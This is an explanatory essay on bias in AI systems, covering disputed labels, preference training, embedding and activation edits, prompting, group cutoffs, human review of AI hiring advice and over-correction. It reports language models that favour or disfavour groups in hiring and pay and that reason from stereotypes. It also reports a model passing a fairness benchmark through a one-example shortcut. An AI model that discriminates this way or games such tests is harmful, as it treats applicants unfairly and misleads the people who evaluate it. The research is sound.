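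The verdict on the offensive phrase can depend on who fills one seat on the jury. If five of the twelve jurors belong to the targeted group, the expected share of "offensive" votes is 49%. If six do, it is 55%. Gordon and colleagues' system can find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, so it can at least warn users about cases like this.

*When the Majority is Wrong* raises the objection that users may not recognise which group a comment targets, or may pick jurors who think as they do. A company that wanted to leave abusive posts up could also choose a lenient jury. The best reply is that a majority vote has a jury too, made up of whoever signed up for the labelling work, and that an openly chosen jury is easier to criticise.

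A platform has to choose between conflicting judgements, because a post either stays up or comes down. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a toxicity classifier's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, when labels from outside the majority were also counted. Much of that drop is unavoidable when people want opposite decisions about the same comment. A perspectivist model can predict who would object to each decision, and the platform can use different juries for different communities, but it still needs a rule for deciding whose objections take priority.

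### Training chatbots on ratings that disagree

The same question comes up when developers train chatbots on ratings. Besides having the reward model predict a spread of scores, a developer can change the ratings used in training. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of changing them.

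They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each rated five chatbot replies to prompts about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. People who rated the same reply disagreed about 85% of the time. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, and Black raters had 44% higher odds than white raters of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness. (These are odds, so the gaps are smaller than they sound. Odds 18% lower turn an even chance into 45%.)

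The researchers then trained seven small and medium-sized language models on different versions of the ratings. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' replies from 0 to 1.

| Ratings used for training | Average fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
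| The average rating for each reply | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did. Part of the reason may be that the model had more data to learn from, since each reply had about three raters. But the amount of data is unlikely to explain everything, because averaging the ratings worked almost as well, and it leaves only one rating per reply, as majority vote does. The benefit seems to come mostly from preserving how strongly people objected overall. A developer could get most of that benefit without recording who objected, but this would do little for a group whose view differs from the average.

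The rating scale had a smaller effect. Five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, and the same ratings converted to yes or no lowered it by 0.198.

The models also differed depending on whose ratings they were trained on. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on white raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on Black raters' ratings, and there was a similar gap between liberals and conservatives. These differences are real but hard to interpret, because GPT-4o-mini scored emotional awareness and its standard may simply be closer to that of white liberals. Finding out which model suits Black users better would require asking them.

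Ali and colleagues also found a trade-off between goals. Training on toxicity ratings alone cut toxicity by 0.243. Training on toxicity and emotional awareness together cut it by only 0.159, with no significant extra gain in emotional awareness.

### Whose views do these models predict badly?

Perspectivist models are least accurate for the people they are meant to help, those whose views a majority vote discards. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 prediction methods on 46 English datasets. The methods used people's ratings of other texts and no demographic information. The researchers calculated how often each person's rating of a text differed from other people's ratings of it.

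Prediction error rose with disagreement. The squared error increased by 2.5% of the square of the scale's range for each standard deviation increase in how unusual a rater was. If a model is typically wrong by 20 points on a 100-point scale for an average rater, it would be wrong by about 25 points for a rater one standard deviation more unusual. The number of labels a rater had given made no significant difference, so collecting more labels from the same people may not help.

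Some of this error may come from careless or inconsistent rating rather than minority views. Careless raters also disagree with others, and no model can predict random clicks. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that raters contradict their own earlier answers about a quarter of the time. The error also does not mean that unusual raters would be better off with a majority label, which ignores them completely.

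Demographic information predicts individual views poorly. In Saakyan and colleagues' eight datasets, age, gender and, where available, ethnicity explained on average about 5% of the variation in how strictly different people rated. Adding a person's rating history helps much more. On the comments used in *When the Majority is Wrong*, Gordon and colleagues' model had an average error of 0.81 points when given only a rater's demographics and 0.61 when also given the rater's identity.

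If group membership explains 5% of the variation between people, two groups of equal size differ on average by almost half a standard deviation, which could easily change a group's majority verdict. The 5% also measures only general strictness, so it misses differences between groups that are equally strict overall but object to different posts. Inferring one person's opinion from their group is a mistake that statisticians call the ecological fallacy. It is more reasonable to use the same information to estimate a group's average opinion, provided that enough of its members have given labels.

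Rater panels often include no one from a small group. If a group makes up 2% of a rater pool, 90% of random five-person panels will contain none of its members. *When the Majority is Wrong* reports a prediction error above 1.24 points for transgender raters and below 0.66 for non-binary raters, compared with 0.69 overall. With so few people in each group, it is hard to know whether these differences would hold with more raters. The paper recommends using predictions to decide where to collect more labels from a community, and warns against using them in place of recruitment.

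Collecting raters' survey and demographic answers creates a privacy risk. In one dataset, more than nine in ten combinations of these answers belonged to only one rater, so someone who knew a few facts about a rater might be able to find that person's labels. Members of a persecuted group may not be safe identifying themselves at all.

A developer can reduce the risk by asking raters for less personal information. A model given only a rater's race, which social media they used and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem did about as well as one given the full list of demographics. Leaving out sexual orientation and gender identity protects raters, but the developer then can't identify raters from those groups when a comment targets them.

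### Can a language model estimate a group's view?

When a developer can't recruit enough members of a group, a language model might estimate what the group thinks. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fallback to Frontline* that a model can sometimes estimate this better than individual members can.

The argument depends on what the developer wants to know. Suppose the developer wants to estimate the share of women who would call a certain comment toxic, and the true share is 70%. One randomly chosen woman's yes-or-no answer, counted as 100% or 0%, has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Averaging the answers of *k* randomly chosen women reduces this to 0.21/*k*. A language model that always guesses 20 points too high has a squared error of 0.04, which is lower than the expected error from averaging five women (0.042) but higher than that from averaging six (0.035).

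Amin and colleagues tested this on 120 online comments, each with labels from at least 50 members of the group it targeted. For women, one estimate from a language model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. The models were also more accurate than individual people who tried to guess the group's average, even when those people belonged to the group.

This advantage holds only when the labelling budget is small and the model's training text covers the group well. Errors grew as the groups became more specific, and were generally larger for less common racial groups. People were better than most models at recognising how the views of men and non-binary people differed on particular comments. Letting a model reason first sometimes made its estimates worse, because it shifted from estimating what people think to applying its own definition of toxicity.

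The method is therefore least reliable for the small groups where developers most need help. Like a shared bias, the model's 20-point error doesn't shrink when the model is asked again, whereas asking more women brings the human average closer to the truth. Developers also can't measure this error without labels from women to compare the model's answers with.

Saakyan and colleagues had less success when they tested whether four language models could predict which items most raters in each cultural quadrant would call unsafe. On the dataset that covered all four quadrants, the models did not consistently beat a rule of always answering "unsafe". The two studies are compatible, since American women are a much more familiar group than, for example, people from secular countries that emphasise survival. Two of the models were somewhat useful for the more modest task of picking out items on which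 the quadrants might disagree, so that people could label those first.

Amin and colleagues accept that even a perfect prediction of raters' votes can't replace the votes when the raters have authority over a decision that affects them. An accurate prediction may serve as well if the raters' role is to provide evidence about what a group thinks.

### Asking the public for rules

Some developers ask people to propose rules instead of rating replies. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants could suggest rules and vote on other people's. The organisers turned the widely supported rules into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge its own replies during training. They called the method Collective Constitutional AI.

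The resulting model showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution in all nine social categories of the BBQ benchmark, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. This is promising for public input, but good BBQ scores have been a poor guide to fair treatment elsewhere. The method doesn't preserve disagreement. It selects rules that people with different opinions support and omits those that divide them, so a protection that matters greatly to a small group may be left out.

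Preference datasets that cover several countries keep more of the differences between raters. PRISM, for example, records who its raters are and where they live. But each person rates their own conversation with a chatbot, so differences between people are hard to separate from differences between conversations.

Ali and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and others, who surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the replies of 21 leading language models. If every reply reflects similar values, raters who want something else cannot express that preference, whichever country they live in. Zhang and others therefore prompted models to write different replies for people to choose between, and found that training then captured people's varied preferences better.

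## What do corrections to the model and to its use achieve?

A developer who can't change the training data can still edit the finished model, give it instructions or change the cutoff for its scores. An employer can also have a person check what the model recommends.

### Taking gender out of a list of numbers

Researchers first tried editing the lists of numbers in word embeddings. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, took their title from an analogy that they found in an embedding trained on Google News articles. They also found that much of the gender bias lay along one direction, roughly the difference between the lists for "he" and "she". If *g* is that direction, scaled to length 1, and *v* is the list for a word such as "nurse", the edit is

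v′ = v − (v · g)g

The product v · g measures how far "nurse" leans towards one sex, and the edit subtracts that amount. A further step makes "nurse" equally close to "he" and "she". Words that have a gender by definition, such as "queen", keep it. The edited embedding did about as well as the original on standard tests of word meaning.

Three years later, *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that this had hidden the bias more than removed it. "Nurse" no longer leaned towards "she", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because the edit had moved all these words together. When a program sorted the edited versions of the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias into two clusters, the clusters matched the words' original gender leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A classifier trained on some of the edited words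 could predict the original leaning of others with 89% accuracy. A program that screens résumés could therefore still learn to favour words associated with men, even if those words were no longer closer to "he" than to "she".

### Adding a company to the test

Language models also represent race and sex partly as directions in their internal numbers. Karvonen and Marks edited these directions after finding that instructions alone did not keep hiring decisions fair (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025).

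Karvonen and Marks began with matched résumés and a plain request to decide whom to interview. When four open models were told not to discriminate, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates was less than 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. Mistral's gap rose to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Wherever bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

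The correction has four steps:

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios that differ only in the race or sex of the person described.
2. Average the model's internal numbers for each group. The difference between the averages gives the direction.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move its internal numbers to the midpoint, at every word and in every layer.

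If white candidates average 6 along the direction and Black candidates average 2, the edit puts everyone at 4. Setting everyone to 0 is simpler, but it left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 in all. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college, although the scenarios used to find the direction contained no such clue. This partly answers Gonen and Goldberg's objection, because the edit reduced bias in decisions that depended on an indirect clue to race. But colleges are only one such clue, and Karvonen and Marks did not try to remove everything the model associates with race.

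The edit lowered Mistral's score on a general knowledge test by 0.1 percentage points and the smaller Gemma 3's by 3.7. Making the edit requires access to a model's internal numbers, so an employer that rents a commercial chatbot can't do it. The researchers tested only Black and white candidates, and only men and women, mostly without detailed job descriptions.

Other work suggests that the success may not extend to every task. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) tested language models used for recommendations. Removing a gender direction made the models' internal representations less sensitive to gender, but their recommendations to men and women did not converge as much.

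A model can also produce fair outputs while retaining internal differences that could make it unfair. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) gave Gemma 3 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name suggested a Black or a white person. Approval rates were equal, but the difference between the two versions inside the model grew from layer to layer. Adding a magnified copy of that difference to the middle layers reversed nearly all decisions of some kinds. Nobody does this to mortgage applications in practice, so the experiment does not show that any applicant would be harmed. Later training is a more practical concern, because Tripathy and Buckmann made the model consistently biased by adjusting fewer than 6,000 numbers. A lender that adapts a fair model to its own needs should therefore test it again afterwards.

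### Telling a model to be fair

The easiest correction is an instruction, which anyone who uses a model can write. Karvonen and Marks tried four, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed account of fair hiring. All four worked in the plain test, but none was reliable once the company details were added. Asking the commercial models to reason before deciding removed the bias that Meta's details had caused, but the bias returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

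A model can reason wrongly by applying a fact about a group to a person. For example, it may conclude that a nurse is a woman because most nurses are women, which sounds logical but may be false. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this deductive stereotyping in *Wait, am I Being Fair?*. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of anti-Muslim bias in six models, 34% of the chains of reasoning that ended in a stereotype cited a supposed statistic about the group as evidence.

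Researchers have tried to interrupt biased reasoning in language models. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) identifies two common faults: using a stereotype as the main justification and inventing irrelevant details. Prompting a model to check its reasoning for these faults reduced bias. *Wait, am I Being Fair?* tests inserting a phrase into the reasoning while the model is still producing it. Phrases found by a search program called Fair-GCG improved results on several fairness benchmarks and reduced bias in open-ended writing. Those found with small models also worked on larger ones.

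Benchmark gains should be interpreted with some caution. Two of the same researchers also worked on *One Example Is Enough to Pass Fairness Benchmarks* (Deng, Arif and colleagues, 2026), which added a single question from the BBQ benchmark, with its answer, to the prompt of a small model that had not yet had any chatbot training. The model's accuracy on BBQ rose from 80% to 99%, higher than the version its developer had trained at length on human feedback. The model had learned to answer "not enough information" when the text didn't identify anyone, which doesn't help when it has to choose between two job applicants. The results on open-ended writing are therefore better evidence that the inserted phrases work than the benchmark scores.

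More reasoning can also make decisions less consistent. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) had three open models predict people's income, reoffending or credit default from short profiles, then changed only the person's sex or race. The prediction changed in 1.7% of 41,404 pairs of profiles without reasoning and in 8.6% with it. Reasoning removed 620 of the original discrepancies but created 3,508 new ones.

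The gaps between groups' overall rates hardly changed, rising in four of the nine combinations of model and task and falling in four. Many of the new discrepancies therefore probably favoured different groups and cancelled out. Pan and colleagues ruled out random sampling as the cause, but changing any word can alter the conclusion of a long chain of reasoning. Some of the changes may therefore have little to do with race or sex, although a borrower who gets a different answer because of one word has still been treated arbitrarily.

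### A different cutoff for each group

A developer can also leave the model as it is and change the score that members of each group need. Suppose an employer has 600 places and 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. The model sorts them into three bands, and its scores are accurate:

| Band | Share who can do the job | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 80% | 400 | 200 |
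| Middle | 50% | 400 | 400 |
| Bottom | 20% | 200 | 400 |

With one cutoff, the employer takes everyone in the top band. To select the groups at equal rates, it could instead take 300 people from group A's top band, all 200 from group B's top band and 100 from group B's middle band.

| | One cutoff | Separate cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, group A | 40% | 30% |
| Selection rate, group B | 20% | 30% |
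| Capable people selected | 480 | 450 |
| Chance of selection for a capable person, group A | 57% | 43% |
| Chance of selection for a capable person, group B | 36% | 48% |

With equal selection rates, the employer loses 30 capable recruits, and 100 people in group A lose their places to people with lower scores. Capable people in the two groups still don't have equal chances. To give them all the same 46% chance, the employer would have to take about 319 people from group A and 281 from group B.

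The employer's loss of capable hires depends on the scores being right. Suppose that past selectors marked group B down, the model copied them, and 80% of the people in group B's middle band can in fact do the job. The separate cutoffs then select 480 capable people, as many as the single cutoff did. The separate cutoffs would still appear to lower accuracy if it were measured against the selectors' decisions, so the developer needs independent evidence, such as how well people from each band do the job once hired.

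Since 1991, Title VII has barred US employers from using different cutoffs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A model's screening score would probably count as such a test. An employer that wants to narrow a gap between groups therefore has to look for a fairer model or a better test and apply one cutoff to everyone. The objection behind the rule is that an applicant who scores between the two cutoffs would get the job as a member of group B but not as a member of group A, which is what a matched-pair test is meant to catch. Separate cutoffs also require the employer to know each applicant's group, and often it doesn't.

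### A person with the last word

Many employers rely on human review to catch a model's mistakes. According to the University of Washington, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said in one survey that they don't reject applicants without human review. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), the university's researchers tested how much protection this review offers.

The researchers recruited 528 people online and gave them up to four tasks each. In each task, a person read a job description and five résumés, then had to pick three candidates within four minutes. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified and served as an attention check. Anyone who avoided the fifth candidate therefore had to favour one group. The researchers simulated the AI's advice so they could control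 its bias, and based the moderate level of bias on how three real models had ranked résumés.

For the eight well-paid jobs, the results were:

| Advice | How often the advice favoured white men | How often people favoured white men |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white men | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against white men | 26% | 25% |
| Recommended only white men | 100% | 90% |
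| Recommended no white men | 0% | 9% |

People reproduced moderate bias almost exactly and resisted extreme bias only a little. Some people said the advice was poor, but it still influenced their choices in some conditions.

The experiment probably overstates how closely experienced recruiters would follow such advice. The four candidates were equally good, so participants could follow the AI to break a tie without choosing a worse candidate, and nobody saw enough cases to notice a pattern. Real candidates differ, which gives recruiters reasons to disagree with the AI. But recruiters are also short of time, and a slight bias matters most when candidates are close.

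The university reports that bias fell by 13% when people took an Implicit Association Test before choosing candidates, and suggests that companies could use such tests in training. The evidence for this is weak. People who took the test first tended to choose more Black and Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. The test also seems to have changed which candidates people preferred for which jobs, and there was no clear sign that it made them follow the AI less.

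A fairer model helped much more, since people given neutral advice chose fairly. Human review therefore adds little protection against a bias that reviewers can't see in a single case. Someone who checked selection rates across hundreds of decisions would be more likely to notice it.

### When a correction goes too far

In early 2024 Google's Gemini produced images of Black Nazis. Google stopped the tool from generating images of people and explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where it should not show a range. This is over-correction, in which an attempt to remove one bias creates another bias or an error.

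The Gemini case prompted Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, to look for something similar in text. They gave three OpenAI models misspelled sentences in the style of a young child and asked for the name, age and gender of a possible writer. GPT-3.5 went against the stereotype for 54% of the boyish sentences and 5% of the girlish ones, compared with 25% and 3% for GPT-4o. When the child had "drawed a boy" as a self-portrait, GPT-3.5 still gave the writer's gender as female nine times out of ten.

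Fulgu and Capraro also asked GPT-4 whether various acts would be acceptable to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). GPT-4 rated abusing a woman 1 and abusing a man 4.2, but the victim's sex made little difference to its ratings of torture. They conclude that developers had trained the model to be sensitive to issues prominent in debates about gender, where abuse is more prominent than torture.

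Newer models don't share one pattern. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026) repeated both tests on ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026. On the children's sentences, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 had the same asymmetry as the old GPT models. Claude's was not significant without the control sentences that stated the child's gender. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 had the opposite asymmetry, and the other five models, including GPT-5.5, had none.

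GPT-5.5 did worse on the moral question. Its average score was 1.0 for abusing a woman and 6.1 for abusing a man, a wider gap than GPT-4's, and there was now a gap for torture too (1.2 and 5.4). Llama 4 Scout rejected every act and DeepSeek V4-Flash accepted them all, whoever the victim was. Each of these scores comes from one sentence repeated up to 50 times, so another wording might change them. Still, a developer can evidently fix an asymmetry on one test while leaving or worsening it on another.

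The same is true of hiring. Karvonen and Marks found that models preferred to interview women, but *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found that five models estimated higher salaries for men. The researchers made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with the same work history, education and skills. Every model's average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. Part of this gap came from wording, because the men's versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the women's used ones such as "empathetic". When both versions had the same wording, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter. The two studies used different models and résumés, but a developer who corrected only the preference for interviewing women could leave women with fewer interviews than before and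 still with lower pay than men.

It is harder to show that training against bias caused these reversals. Fulgu and Capraro report that GPT often cited diversity when they questioned its answers, but a model's explanation is weak evidence of what shaped its answers. The evidence is better for OLMo 3, whose later training stages increased the share of female characters. Safety training can also leave implicit bias in place or increase it, so a model that is over-corrected on direct questions may still be under-corrected on indirect ones.

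### What should a corrected model reflect?

We can say that a correction has gone too far only if we have decided where it should have stopped. Suppose that 90% of a country's nurses are women, and someone asks an image generator for 100 pictures of a nurse. If the pictures should reflect the country's actual nurses, about 90 should show women. If the goal is equal outcomes, 50 should. Equal treatment doesn't require a particular number, but it does require that male and female nurses look equally competent.

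Some of the remedies in use are meant to make treatment equal, and others to change outcomes. Karvonen and Marks' edit is meant to make an applicant's race and sex irrelevant. It would leave in place any gap between groups caused by unequal schooling. Separate cutoffs for each group can close that gap, but only by treating people with the same score differently. Rewarding a model for diversity, which worked well in the hiring game with invented groups, is also meant to change outcomes.

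People who favour equal treatment argue that no applicant should be disadvantaged by a group difference they didn't cause. People who favour equal outcomes reply that applicants from the other group already are. Part of this dispute is factual, because separate cutoffs harm an employer much less if the scores are biased. The rest is about who should bear the burden of past unfairness, which better measurement can't resolve.

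Some researchers think that models now treat groups identically too often. Wang and colleagues warn that existing ways to reduce bias may backfire when a difference between groups matters. For example, calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models can recognise such cases but fall back on identical treatment because it is simpler. They first asked the model whether group membership should matter, then asked for its decision. They compared this method with four others across ten models and four sets of questions. In 28 of the 40 comparisons, it led models to recognise the most cases where groups should be treated differently.

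How much the scores show depends on whether one accepts the answer key. One question asks whether there should be an effort to raise the representation of Black Americans, white Americans or neither among university and college teachers. The expected answer is Black Americans, because they are under-represented. Someone who believes in equal treatment could understand the facts and still answer "neither", so a higher score partly measures agreement with one side of the dispute.

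The right target for a correction depends on the use, as Google's images showed. Historical pictures should follow the facts. Equal treatment is a sensible default for decisions about individuals, but the case for adjusting outcomes is stronger where there is independent evidence that the scores are biased. The right edit to the model also depends on the use. A résumé screener rarely needs information about an applicant's sex, but a chatbot that ignored a patient's sex would give bad advice about prostate cancer.
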